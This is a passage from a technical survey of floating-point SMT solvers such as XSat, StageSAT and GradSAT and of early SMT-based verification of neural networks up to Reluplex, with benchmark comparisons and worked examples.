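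Each attempt therefore takes very little computation. A layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each needs close to 40 million gates as a circuit, but only about 20,000 additions and multiplications as a program. At a billion operations per second, R could run about 50,000 times a second. Ben Khadra and colleagues add that the method can in principle handle any function a computer can execute, including sines and logarithms. A sigmoid network would therefore pose no special problem, even though QF_FP has no exponential function.

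The released tool is much more limited. The README of *XSat* by zhoulaifu (Fu's GitHub user name) lists addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and negation, and the comparisons ≤, <, ≥, > and =. It omits square root, remainder, maximum and the `ite` that the previous section used for ReLUs. Krahl and colleagues name `ite` among parSAT's additions.

The C program above therefore goes slightly beyond the released XSat. The simplest way to encode the running network in XSat is to write each ReLU as a pair of clauses, as in the previous example. But r1 and r2 then become unknowns, so the search has to find four numbers instead of two, and r1 and r2 must be correct to the last bit. A network with 1,000 ReLUs would have 1,000 extra unknowns.

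### Basin hopping

Minimising R is hard because a search that only goes downhill can end at a local minimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. An example from Fu and Su is the formula

2ˣ ≤ 5,   x² ≥ 5,   x ≥ 0,

whose real solutions lie between √5 ≈ 2.24 and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. If R adds up the squared violations, it falls steadily from 25 at x = 0 to 0 at x = √5, so a downhill search from any start between them succeeds. From x = −4 it fails. On the negative side R has a local minimum of 4.75 at about x = −2.12, where the violations of the second and third conditions balance. To get from there to a solution, the search has to cross the ridge at 0.

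XSat uses basin hopping, an algorithm from computational chemistry, in the version that comes with the Python library SciPy. Fu and Su's pseudocode has these steps:

1. Start somewhere and go downhill to a local minimum.
2. Add a random displacement and go downhill again from the new point.
3. If the new minimum is lower than the old one, move there. If it is higher by an amount h, move there anyway with probability e⁻ʰ.
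4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the example, a jump of more than 2.12 to the right crosses the ridge, and the next descent reaches a solution. If the jumps never exceeded 0.5, every descent would lead back to −2.12. Ben Khadra and colleagues encountered this problem on a standard test function whose minimum is 0. With the default settings, basin hopping stayed at a local minimum of 6.056, and it reached 0 only after they increased the step size to 2. XSat also restarts from several initial points, so it depends less on any one of them.

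Step 3 works poorly with ULPs unless the solver rescales the distances. The probability of moving is 37% for an increase of 1, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for an increase of 100, and 100 ULPs is a tiny difference. Without rescaling, the search in effect accepts only improvements, so it can escape a local minimum only through a lucky jump or a restart.

parSAT's version of basin hopping descends with Powell's method, which minimises along one direction at a time and needs no derivatives. Fu and Su use the same method in CoverMe, a tool that generates test inputs for numerical programs, with 5 jumps from each of 500 random starts. On 40 functions from Sun's C mathematics library, CoverMe's inputs reached 90.8% of the branches on average, while random testing, given far more time, reached 38.0%. This is good evidence that minimisation finds inputs that random sampling misses, though each function had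 only one or two inputs. *Effective Floating-Point Analysis via Weak-Distance Minimization* (2019) presents a theory that includes satisfiability and branch testing as special cases.

### The running query by hand

The binary32 number nearest to 0.9 has the bit pattern 1,063,675,494 when read as an integer. Since 0 has the pattern 0, an output of 0 is that many steps away from the target. Inside the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] only the last term of R matters, and some of its values are:

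| Input | N | 0.9 − N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.9 | 1,063,675,494 |
| (0.001, 0) | 0.001 | 0.899 | 82,007,031 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 26,843,545 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5,033,164 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

At (0.8, 0.2) the output has covered two thirds of the ordinary distance from 0 to 0.9, but 99.5% of the distance in ULPs. The distortion is strongest next to the diagonal x1 = x2. If the search starts at (0.5, 0.5) and lowers x2 by one ULP, N rises from 0 to 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003. This practically negligible change in the input reduces R by 80%, to 208,037,478, although N has barely moved towards 0.9.

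Every doubling of N takes 8,388,608 steps, however small N is, so R measures roughly the logarithm of N. Inside the box, the search still moves in the right direction, because R falls whenever N rises towards 0.9. The trouble comes when reducing the violation of one condition increases the violation of another. At (1, 0.5) the output is 0.5 and R is 6,710,886. If the optimiser changes only x1, raising it to 1.4, the output reaches 0.9 and the last term falls to zero, but x1 now violates x1 ≤ 1 by 3,355,443 steps. R has halved, even though the search has moved from a permitted input to a forbidden one.

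This happens because the gap between neighbouring binary32 numbers is twice as large above 1 as just below it. Leaving the box by some amount therefore adds only half as many steps as the same rise in the output removes. At (1.4, 0.5), changing one coordinate alone cannot reduce R. Raising or lowering x1 increases it, raising x2 increases it, and lowering x2 leaves it the same. The search can escape by lowering x2 first and then x1. A random jump that brings x2 below 0.1 is enough, because x1 can then return to 1 with the output still above 0.9. Powell's method can also try combined directions, so it would not necessarily stop at (1.4, 0.5).

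Researchers disagree about how serious such problems are in practice. Ben Khadra and colleagues concede that these functions are not smooth but find them more regular than the functions usually used to test optimisers. On one competition formula, basin hopping quickly found a solution starting from (−10⁹, −10⁹). Zhang and colleagues call a purely ULP-based landscape highly discontinuous and partly blame this for XSat's trouble with large formulas. The two groups may disagree because they looked at different problems, since Ben Khadra's formula has two variables and some of Zhang's have 20 or more.

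### The evaluation

Fu and Su tested XSat on 34 benchmarks from the SMT competition. According to zhoulaifu, its answers agreed with those of MathSAT and Z3, and it was more than 700 times faster on average. The sample run in the README takes less than two minutes for all 34, including compilation.

Part of XSat's speedup comes from doing less work. On a formula without solutions, MathSAT and Z3 have to prove that none exist, while XSat stops when its search has found no zero. The average speedup over the 34 benchmarks can also be large because the other solvers are very slow on a few of them.

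Ben Khadra and colleagues reproduced most of XSat's published results with their own code. They also ran basin hopping on the full Griggio suite of 214 formulas, with one start per formula and a limit of ten minutes:

| Solver | Sat | Unsat | Timeout or error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basin hopping | 89 | 113 | 12 | 4.4 s |
| MathSAT | 100 | 68 | 46 | 55.5 s |
| Z3 | 85 | 60 | 69 | 71.4 s |

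Here basin hopping is about 13 times as fast as MathSAT and 16 times as fast as Z3. The averages leave out timeouts, so they understate the gap. Basin hopping found more solutions than Z3, which is impressive for a method that uses no information about the formula except the values of R. But MathSAT found 100, so basin hopping missed at least 11 satisfiable formulas, and its 113 "unsat" answers are guesses.

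### A zero is a solution, a positive minimum proves nothing

If the search ends at a point where R is 0, that point satisfies the formula, however the search got there. If it ends at a positive value, that value alone does not show whether the true minimum is positive and the formula is unsatisfiable, or the true minimum is 0 and the optimiser missed it.

Two small formulas show this. The query N > 1 is unsat, and its R at (1, 0) is 1 because the output would have to rise by one step. Zhang and colleagues' formula "x > 0 and x ≤ 10⁻¹⁶⁰" is sat, but its R at x = 0 is also 1 because x would have to rise by one step. An optimiser that returns these points reports the same minimum for both formulas. Since 1 is the smallest positive value R can take, a low value doesn't show that a solution exists either. Zhang and colleagues note that XSat can miss the solutions of a formula like the second one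 if its step sizes can't take it from 0 to a number as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰.

XSat nevertheless prints "unsat" when it finds no zero, and this answer is sometimes wrong:

- In the README, zhoulaifu warns that XSat sometimes gives an incorrect result on sin2.c.10, one of the original 34 benchmarks, and suspects a bug or too few iterations.
- Wintersteiger (2015), in *lt-has-solution-16531.smt2*, supplied a randomly generated formula with just two variables and three assertions. In the 2017 SMT competition, XSat answered unsat after 8 seconds, while Z3 and COLIBRI each found it satisfiable in under 0.3 seconds.
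- Zhang and colleagues ran XSat on 49 formulas of at least 20 kilobytes, of which 26 are satisfiable. XSat called 12 of those 26 unsat. One of them has 26 variables, and XSat gave up on it after 8 seconds, while their own solver found a solution in 102.

The third result is the most telling, because Fu is a co-author and the test covers a whole suite. On large formulas, an "unsat" from XSat is weak evidence. parSAT correctly returns "unknown" instead.

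A zero of R reliably indicates a solution only if the compiled program does the same arithmetic as the formula. A compiler that fuses a multiplication with an addition, or that reorders a sum under an option such as `-ffast-math`, changes R. Checking the solution separately guards against this and is far easier than finding it. Ben Khadra and colleagues used Z3 to check every solution that goSAT found.

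### Searching a network for counterexamples

For a neural network, a zero of R is a counterexample, but a positive minimum proves nothing. The running example is only an illustration, not a reported use of XSat. XSat's benchmarks, such as div3.c.50 and mult1.c.30, do not come from neural networks.

If R calls the deployed network itself, with the same library on the same chip, a counterexample holds for that network by construction. Execution also avoids having to fix the order of the sums in advance, which a bit-blasting query must do.

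Local robustness is easy to express in the algebra. For the picture of a cat, R has two terms per pixel to keep the pixel within ε of its original value, and one term for y_dog ≥ y_cat. With more classes, a violation means that at least one wrong class scores as high as the right one, and the rules turn this "or" into a product. If each of 999 wrong classes is 10 million steps behind, the product is 10⁶⁹⁹³, far beyond the largest binary64 number of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. R would be infinite almost everywhere and could not guide the search. If one distance is 0 after the others have overflowed, the product is ∞ × 0, which is NaN, and the solver could miss a real counterexample. Taking the minimum of the distances instead avoids both problems and still gives a representing function.

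Minimising R over the inputs is close to what a gradient-based adversarial attack does. The attack starts from a correctly classified input and computes how the margin between the correct class's score and the others changes with each input coordinate. It then takes a small step that reduces this margin, returns to the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats. As with XSat, running the network can confirm a counterexample the attack finds, but failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

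The main difference is that an attack uses derivatives and XSat does not. R changes only in whole steps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and XSat has to rely on function values. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, trying each direction once takes 784 line searches, or nearly 16,000 runs of the network at 20 evaluations per search. An attack gets all 784 derivatives of an ordinary margin with about as much computation as a few runs. It should therefore search for counterexamples much faster on large networks, although R can express conditions that a standard attack does not cover, such as arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or".

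An attack that follows derivatives can get stuck where they are 0. At (0.8, 0.2) the derivatives of N are 1 and −1, so an attack on N < 0.9 raises x1 and lowers x2, and a step of 0.16 in each takes it to (0.96, 0.04), where N is 0.92. At (0.5, 0.5), however, both ReLUs have input 0, and common machine-learning software sets the derivative of a ReLU to 0 there, so the attack doesn't move unless it starts again from a random point. XSat's R is at its highest value in the box at that same input, but almost any step away from the diagonal lowers it.

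## The solvers that followed XSat, 2017 to 2026

XSat finds many solutions quickly, but it has only one optimiser, gets stuck on many large formulas, and prints "unsat" when it has only failed to find a solution. Each of its successors addresses one or two of these weaknesses. The best now find more solutions than exact solvers within the same time limit, but none can prove by searching that a formula has no solution.

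### More optimisers, then many at once

With XSat, the user has to compile the representing function in a separate step. goSAT, by Ben Khadra and colleagues, compiles the function in memory immediately after reading the formula. It then calls an optimiser from the open-source library NLopt.

Ben Khadra and colleagues tried four NLopt optimisers on the Griggio suite of 214 formulas. The best was CRS2, a random search that keeps a population of points and tries to replace the worst one. It found 91 solutions, two more than XSat's basin hopping, and averaged 2.6 seconds per formula compared with XSat's 4.4. ISRES, an evolutionary method, found 88, and MLSL, which restarts local searches, found 56. DIRECT, a deterministic method, found 45. Deterministic methods can be guaranteed to reach the global minimum eventually, but 500,000 evaluations per formula were far too few. Each method ran once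 per formula with roughly tuned settings, so the small differences between the top methods mean little. goSAT's main gains over XSat were speed and convenience.

parSAT, by Krahl and colleagues, runs several optimisers in parallel and stops as soon as one of them reaches zero. Krahl and colleagues chose the mix by experiment. With one thread each for basin hopping, CRS2 and ISRES, basin hopping was the first to find a solution in 47% of cases. With ten threads each, its share rose to 91%. They suspect that basin hopping benefits more from extra threads because it starts from a single point, while the other two methods first have to build a population. Their final version uses 14 threads for basin hopping and three for each of the others, all from different random starts.

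In the best of ten runs on the Griggio suite, parSAT found solutions to 102 formulas, in an average of 0.1 seconds. On the other 112, it used up its whole budget of evaluations and returned "unknown". Bitwuzla found solutions to 108 formulas but took 32.7 seconds on average. Krahl and colleagues calculate that the two together would have found 113, including five that Bitwuzla missed within ten minutes. They also tested 13 formulas about approximations of the logarithm and the exponential function in the Cardano blockchain, where a solution is an input on which an approximation breaks a required property. Each solver found solutions to ten of these, in an average of 0.1 seconds for parSAT and 37.9 for Bitwuzla. All these averages cover only formulas for which the solver found a solution.

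### Counting violated conditions

Another way to avoid a jagged distance function is to do without distances. Liew, Cadar and colleagues (2019), in *Just Fuzz It*, translate the formula into a program with one "if" per condition and a last line that only a solution can reach. For the query N ≥ 0.9 on the running network, the program has this form:

```
if (x1 >= 0)   {} else return 0;
if (x1 <= 1)   {} else return 0;
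if (x2 >= 0)   {} else return 0;
if (x2 <= 1)   {} else return 0;
float y = N(x1, x2);
if (y >= 0.9f) {} else return 0;
return 1;
```

Their solver, JFS, passes this program to a fuzzer, a tool that generates many test inputs to find bugs. The fuzzer changes and combines earlier inputs, and keeps any new input that reaches code no earlier one has reached. An input that passes the first two conditions and fails the third is therefore a useful starting point for further changes.

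The fuzzer has no guidance within a single condition, because outputs of 0.1 and 0.89 fail at the same line. This hardly matters for N ≥ 0.9, since a uniformly random point in the box has a 1% chance of passing, but for N ≥ 0.999 the chance is one in a million. Equations are harder still, because two random 64-bit numbers are almost never equal. JFS handles the simplest case by using the same input bits for variables that must be equal.

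Liew and colleagues compared JFS with seven solvers on 1,344 benchmarks from the SMT competition. They found it competitive with MathSAT and Z3 on floating-point formulas but not on formulas that contain only bit-vectors. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, JFS solved 69 of 111 satisfiable formulas from its own benchmark set, while Bitwuzla solved 108.

The evolutionary search in *QSF* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes into account both how many conditions an assignment violates and by how much in total. The paper compares an assignment that violates one condition by 64 with another that violates two conditions by a total of 2. Counting violations favors the first and adding up distances favors the second, but either could be the better starting point. QSF also changes the exponent and the fraction of a number separately. A change to the exponent can double a number in one step,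 which would take many small changes to the fraction.

Counting violated conditions doesn't always help the search. In the running query, (1, 0.5) and (1.4, 0.5) each violate one condition, so the count doesn't show that the second point is outside the permitted box.

Yang and colleagues tested QSF and other solvers on 266 formulas from SMT-LIB and 3,493 constraints from real floating-point programs, leaving out all formulas known to be unsat. Bitwuzla did better than QSF on the SMT-LIB formulas, although the two together did better than any other pair. On the constraints from real programs, QSF did better than every other solver tested. Results on SMT-LIB therefore don't reliably predict how these solvers rank on formulas from another source, such as neural networks.

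### Near misses

Grater, which Qian Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces ULP distances with continuous functions and follows their gradients. A gradient search often gets very close to zero without reaching it, partly because of rounding errors in the function itself. Grater therefore accepts any value below a small tolerance.

This can produce false solutions. Zhang and colleagues report that Grater answered sat on the formula qurt.c.5 after 1,178 seconds, although Bitwuzla proved it unsat in 0.22 seconds. A tolerance could cause the same error on the running network. At (1, 0) the output is exactly 1, so its shortfall for the query N > 1 is 0, and a solver that accepts small shortfalls could return this input as a counterexample to the true property N ≤ 1.

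Checking each candidate exposes such errors, but it doesn't find the exact solution that may lie a few floating-point numbers away.

### The three stages of StageSAT

StageSAT, by Zhang and colleagues, starts with squared errors, which are easy to minimise, and switches to ULP distances once the search is close. ULP distances are hard to minimise but, unlike squared errors, can certify an exact solution.

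Stage 1 searches for a promising region. For an inequality such as N ≥ 0.9, its objective contains the squared violation max(0, 0.9 − N)². In the running query, this objective removes the trap at (1.4, 0.5), where no change to a single coordinate reduces the ULP distance. The squared error there is 0.4² = 0.16, all from the violated bound x1 ≤ 1. If the search lowers x1 to 1.2, the bound and the output are each off by 0.2, and the error falls to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Lowering x2 to 0.3 then raises the output to 0.9 and halves the error again. By repeating these two moves, the search approaches the permitted box.

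StageSAT treats linear equations differently. Zhang and colleagues explain why with the formula

x = 1,   y = x,

whose only solution is (1, 1). The obvious objective is (x − 1)² + (y − x)². Moving from (2, 2) to (2, 1) reduces the distance to the solution from 1.41 to 1, but it raises this objective from 1 to 2. A search that only goes downhill would reject the move.

StageSAT instead collects the linear equations into a system Av = b, where v is the vector of all variables, and measures the squared distance from v to the nearest solution of the system. That solution is the orthogonal projection

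Π(v) = v − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)†(Av − b).

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when some equations are redundant. In the example, every point projects to (1, 1), so the objective becomes (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², which falls from 2 to 1 on the same move. For a single equation, the projection only divides the squared error by a constant, so it matters mainly when several equations share variables.

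Zhang and colleagues prove that, among points that satisfy all the other conditions, a lower objective means a smaller distance to the solutions of the linear equations. They conclude that the search also gets closer to a solution of the whole formula, arguing that the two solution sets coincide locally. That conclusion doesn't always hold. With the equation y = 0 and the condition y ≤ x, a move from (5, −4) to (−3, −3) lowers the objective from 16 to 9 but increases the distance to the nearest solution of both from 4 to 4.24. The closest point on the line y = 0 is now (−3, 0), which violates y ≤ x. The projection is a good heuristic, but the search can still move away from a solution.

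Stage 2 starts from the result of stage 1 and minimises a representing function that sums squared ULP distances. Suppose stage 1 ends with x one ULP above 1 and y two ULPs above x. The objective is then 1² + 2² = 5, and it reaches 0 only at the exact solution.

An ordinary optimiser can get stuck at this point, because its steps are too coarse to move a variable by exactly one ULP. Stage 3 therefore tries moving each variable by a whole number of ULPs, up to 100 in either direction. In the example, moving x down by one ULP and y by three gives (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues consider this stage necessary for chains such as x2 = x1, x3 = x2, and so on up to x20, where correcting one variable can break the next equation. With 20 variables there are about 10⁴⁶ combinations, so StageSAT can't try them all and uses a form of basin hopping here too.

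In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode for StageSAT, Z3 checks every candidate before the solver answers sat. If the candidates from stages 2 and 3 both fail the check, StageSAT starts again from a random point. After a fixed number of restarts, it returns "unsat-guess", a verdict without proof.

### How StageSAT compares

Zhang and colleagues tested StageSAT and eight other solvers on 443 formulas, with a limit of 20 minutes for each. They divided the Griggio suite by file size into Small (up to 10 kilobytes), Middle, and Large (over 20 kilobytes). The other formulas, all satisfiable, came from the benchmark sets for JFS and Grater. The table shows how many satisfiable formulas each solver found a correct solution for.

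| Solver | Large (26) | Middle (29) | Small (63) | JFS set (111) | Grater set (118) | All (347) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StageSAT | 24 | 29 | 63 | 111 | 118 | 345 |
| Bitwuzla | 19 | 29 | 63 | 108 | 117 | 336 |
| cvc5 | 19 | 29 | 63 | 104 | 118 | 333 |
| Grater | 15 | 26 | 63 | 107 | 118 | 329 |
| XSat | 12 | 29 | 62 | 101 | 115 | 319 |
| MathSAT | 12 | 28 | 63 | 102 | 111 | 316 |
| Z3 | 10 | 19 | 56 | 85 | 103 | 273 |
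| goSAT | 8 | 23 | 58 | 88 | 92 | 269 |
| JFS | 4 | 9 | 53 | 69 | 40 | 175 |

StageSAT found 345 of the 347 and returned no false solutions. The Large set accounts for five of the nine formulas by which it leads Bitwuzla, and individual formulas there show how much StageSAT and the exact solvers differ:

- On one formula with seven variables, StageSAT found a solution in 0.09 seconds. Bitwuzla needed 51 minutes in a separate test with a limit of 48 hours.
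- On sin.c.125, which has 381 variables, StageSAT took about six minutes. Bitwuzla found nothing in 48 hours.
- On sqrt.c.25, StageSAT took almost ten minutes and cvc5 about one second.
- On qurt.c.25, which is unsat, StageSAT reached the 20-minute limit without a verdict. Bitwuzla had a proof in 0.01 seconds.

It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of solver side by side, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

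The StageSAT paper describes its solver as about ten times faster on average than XSat, goSAT and Grater. But in the paper's own tables, XSat has a lower average time on all five sets, for example 134 seconds against StageSAT's 208 on Large. XSat often stops early with a wrong "unsat", so its low average doesn't show that it searches better. Grater was also about twice as fast as StageSAT on the Grater set. The tables give better support for StageSAT's speed advantage over exact solvers. Bitwuzla averaged 444 seconds on Large (StageSAT took 208), 104 on the JFS set (StageSAT took 13) and 64 on the Grater set (StageSAT took 10).

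Zhang and colleagues removed parts of StageSAT one at a time and repeated the test on Large. Stage 1, which starts with smooth errors, had the largest effect of the parts tested. Without it, the solver found 13 solutions instead of 24, and timeouts rose from 4 to 14. The solver found 21 solutions without the projection and 22 without stage 3. They did not test a version without stage 2 because they believe Large contains no formulas that need it.

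In the same experiment, StageSAT returned "unsat-guess" 94 times across the five sets and was right every time. Even if these formulas were a random sample of the ones a user might have, 94 correct guesses would only show that the error rate is probably below about 3%. The verdict also depends on details of the search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced squared errors with absolute errors in stage 1, the solver returned "unsat-guess" for 27 formulas in Large. At least four of these guesses were wrong, because only 23 formulas in that set are unsat.

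### GradSAT

Stage 1 of StageSAT adds up the errors of all conditions, so a few conditions with steep gradients can determine the direction of the search while the others make no progress. The first author of StageSAT later proposed a remedy. Zhang (2026), in *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization*, borrows it from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once and the task with the largest gradients can crowd out the rest. The resulting solver, GradSAT, treats each clause as a task and minimises

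w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where Lⱼ is the squared error of clause j and wⱼ is a weight that changes during the search. Each step has four parts:

1. For every clause, compute the length Gⱼ of the gradient of wⱼLⱼ, and take the average G over all clauses.
2. Compute how much of its initial error each clause still has, and divide by the average over all clauses. The result rⱼ is above 1 for clauses that lag behind.
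3. Adjust the weights to bring each Gⱼ closer to the target G · rⱼ^α, then rescale them so that they add up to n. The constant α, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, controls how much extra weight the lagging clauses get.
4. Move the variables a short way downhill on the weighted sum.

Suppose two clauses have gradients of length 100 and 1 and have made equal progress. With equal weights, the first clause almost entirely determines the direction. Balanced weights of about 0.02 and 1.98 give both weighted gradients a length of about 1.98.

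GradSAT runs this search on a GPU. It simplifies the formula algebraically and translates it into a program for the machine-learning library PyTorch. It also merges many small operations into a few large ones, because starting each small operation would take longer than the arithmetic. The simplification uses rules for real numbers that may not hold after rounding, so this phase gives only a starting point. StageSAT's search over neighbouring floating-point numbers then looks for an exact solution.

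GradSAT found the same number of solutions as StageSAT on every set, 345 of 347 in total, and also timed out on four formulas in Large. The difference is in the average time per formula, in seconds:

| Set | GradSAT | StageSAT | XSat | Grater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 104.70 | 208.00 | 134.02 | 819.24 |
| Middle | 4.96 | 8.59 | 1.06 | 337.13 |
| Small | 0.69 | 1.64 | 0.46 | 471.50 |
| JFS set | 7.22 | 13.10 | 13.04 | 71.86 |
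| Grater set | 6.01 | 10.34 | 1.62 | 4.88 |

GradSAT is roughly twice as fast as StageSAT, but XSat is faster on three of the sets and Grater on its own set.

It is unclear how much of the speedup comes from balancing the gradients. Zhang lists the test machine as a server with an RTX 5090 GPU, while the StageSAT experiments ran on a laptop processor. Yet the times for the older solvers match the earlier results to a hundredth of a second, so Zhang probably copied them instead of rerunning the solvers. Zhang also didn't test GradSAT with equal weights on the same GPU, which would have separated the effect of balancing from that of the hardware.

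### Formula sizes and network sizes

None of these evaluations reports a query about a neural network. The formulas whose origin is clear come from numerical functions such as sine and square root, or from the analysis of ordinary programs.

The two largest formulas in Zhang and colleagues' tests each have 531 variables, fewer than the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. StageSAT found no solution to either in 48 hours. A query about an image is probably harder than the variable counts suggest, because every pixel is a free input. The formulas sin.c.75, sin.c.125 and sin.c.175 have 231, 381 and 531 variables, three more each time the number in the name rises by one, so most of their variables are likely to be intermediate results of a repeated calculation, with only a few free inputs.

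Networks also produce much longer formulas. The largest file in the Large set is 281 kilobytes. A single layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights, and a binary32 constant written bit by bit in SMT-LIB takes 45 characters, so the weights alone would fill 450 kilobytes.

Size is only a rough measure of difficulty. If a network has many counterexamples near an image, a search may find one quickly despite the large number of inputs. A small formula can also be hard for one method and trivial for another, as with the seven-variable formula that took Bitwuzla 51 minutes. Still, there is no direct evidence that any of these solvers works on networks of practical size.

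GradSAT seems the best suited to checking neural networks, since it uses derivatives and a GPU. But many networks are already PyTorch programs, and GradSAT would need the network as a formula with separate operations for every weight, which it would then translate back into PyTorch. A gradient-based attack works on the original program and keeps its efficient matrix operations. GradSAT's remaining advantages would be its support for arbitrary logical conditions and its exact final search, though the exact search matters only when a counterexample violates the property by a few ULPs.

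## SMT on neural networks up to Reluplex, 2010 to 2017

Research on proving properties of neural networks began separately from work on floating-point solvers, and mostly treated a network as a function over the real numbers. The networks grew from three hidden neurons in a 2010 test case to 300 in 2017, when Reluplex, a solver built around the ReLU, proved properties of networks that size. General SMT solvers did poorly on such networks throughout this period, and most of the progress came from building the behavior of a neuron directly into the solver.

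### Replacing the sigmoid with steps

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) checks a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network has six inputs, three hidden neurons with sigmoid activations and one output. The positions in all 141 training examples lie between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and Pulina and Tacchella checked whether the network could ever predict a position outside that range.

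Pulina and Tacchella covered the sigmoid with boxes of equal width p. The slope of the curve is never more than 1/4, so a height of p/4 is enough for each box. Their tool, NeVer, works as follows:

1. It asks the solver HySAT whether the boxes allow an output outside the safe range.
2. If the answer is unsat, the property holds for the real-number network.
3. If the answer is sat, NeVer takes the midpoint of the input region that HySAT returned and runs the original network on it. An output outside the range confirms the counterexample.
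4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only because the boxes are too coarse. NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

NeVer took eight rounds and about two seconds to find a real counterexample to the range ±0.35. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575, which took 11 rounds and six seconds. When Pulina and Tacchella added spurious counterexamples to the training data, labelled with the network's own outputs, and retrained the network, NeVer could prove a tighter range of ±0.45.

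The times are short because the boxes stayed coarse. For the easy range ±0.65, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Larger networks also need more boxes. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), this line of work never handled networks with more than about 20 hidden neurons.

### Why a general solver struggled

The solver iSAT3, a successor of HySAT, can reason about exponentials directly by narrowing intervals, so it doesn't need boxes. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used it in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and outputs the force on the cart. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) reports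 that the networks in the 2015 study had 26 nodes.

A controller has to stay safe over time, so the query contains a copy of the network and the physics for each 20-millisecond step. With a 15-minute limit, iSAT3 could check a simple property over three steps, or 0.06 seconds of movement, but timed out at four.

Scheibler and colleagues traced this to the way iSAT3 breaks formulas down. Each constraint may contain only one operation, so every intermediate result gets its own variable, and encoding the physics of a single step takes more than 400 constraints. The solver often updates these variables in an inefficient order. For example, if h1 = x + h2 and h2 = x², and the solver responds to a change in x by updating h1 first, it has to update h1 again after updating h2. iSAT3 also discards very small improvements to a range, because otherwise it could go on making them forever. The ranges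 then stay wider than necessary, and the solver has to split more cases.

To address this, Scheibler and colleagues added functions to iSAT3 that compute the network and the physics as a whole, which hides the intermediate results from the search. Checking the simple property then took 0.4 seconds for three steps and 75 seconds for 500, though the 500-step run needed 1,024-bit numbers to keep the intervals from becoming uselessly wide. For a harder property, which requires reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs, the reported runs stop at ten steps. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that they could check only short time spans and very basic properties. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) added a dedicated rule for the sigmoid to iSAT, which worked better than approximating the curve.

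### ReLUs in linear real arithmetic

A ReLU network needs neither boxes nor exponentials. As in the query for N ≤ 1, each neuron's input t is a linear expression, and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases:

(t ≥ 0 and r = t)   or   (t ≤ 0 and r = 0).

In SMT-LIB, a ReLU can be written in one line, `(assert (= r (ite (>= t 0) t 0)))`, which Katz and colleagues used when they tried general solvers on networks. The encoding is exact for a network that computes in real numbers. It is also small, since a neuron with 100 inputs takes one equation for its weighted sum and one such line.

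Once the solver has fixed the phase of every ReLU, it can solve the remaining linear program in polynomial time. Some phases follow from the range of the input. For example, a ReLU whose input always lies between 0.2 and 3 must be active. But if k ReLUs have inputs that may be positive or negative, the solver may have to examine up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases, each with its own linear program, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations for k = 300.

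Many combinations of phases are impossible. For example, the two ReLUs of the running network are never both active. In a network with two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer divides the plane along a line, and 50 lines make at most 1,276 regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ combinations of phases. Later layers subdivide these regions. For five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, the same kind of count gives an upper limit of about 10³⁸ regions, still too many to enumerate. A solver also has to find out which combinations are impossible. Clause learning can help, but Katz and colleagues report that general solvers showed the exponential growth in practice too.

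### Boolean formulas as networks

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this growth altogether, because deciding queries about ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as other problems in NP by starting from 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a formula whose clauses have three literals each. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. If a network query can express any such formula without becoming much longer, a fast algorithm for network queries would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

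Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with three clauses:

(a or b or c)   and   (not a or b or not c)   and   (not b or c or d).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. Each clause turns into 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals. This is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. For the middle clause it gives

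1 − max(0, 1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c)) = 1 − max(0, a + c − b − 1).

The clause is false only for a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, where the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If b is also 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. The network's output y is the sum of the three clause values, and the query is whether y can equal 3. The input (a, b, c, d) = (0, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 3.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, negated or not. Each sum s is then 1.5 and each clause counts as true, so the query would be sat for every 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution. The construction therefore needs a test that only 0 and 1 pass.

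Katz and colleagues proposed requiring

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a very small ε, which they believed would force x to be close to 0 or 1. It doesn't. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so exactly the input that causes the trouble passes. Sälzer and Lange found the error and repaired the proof. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use a different test that also works. For x in [0, 1], they require

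x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0.

The left side equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x from there on, so it is 0 only at the two ends.

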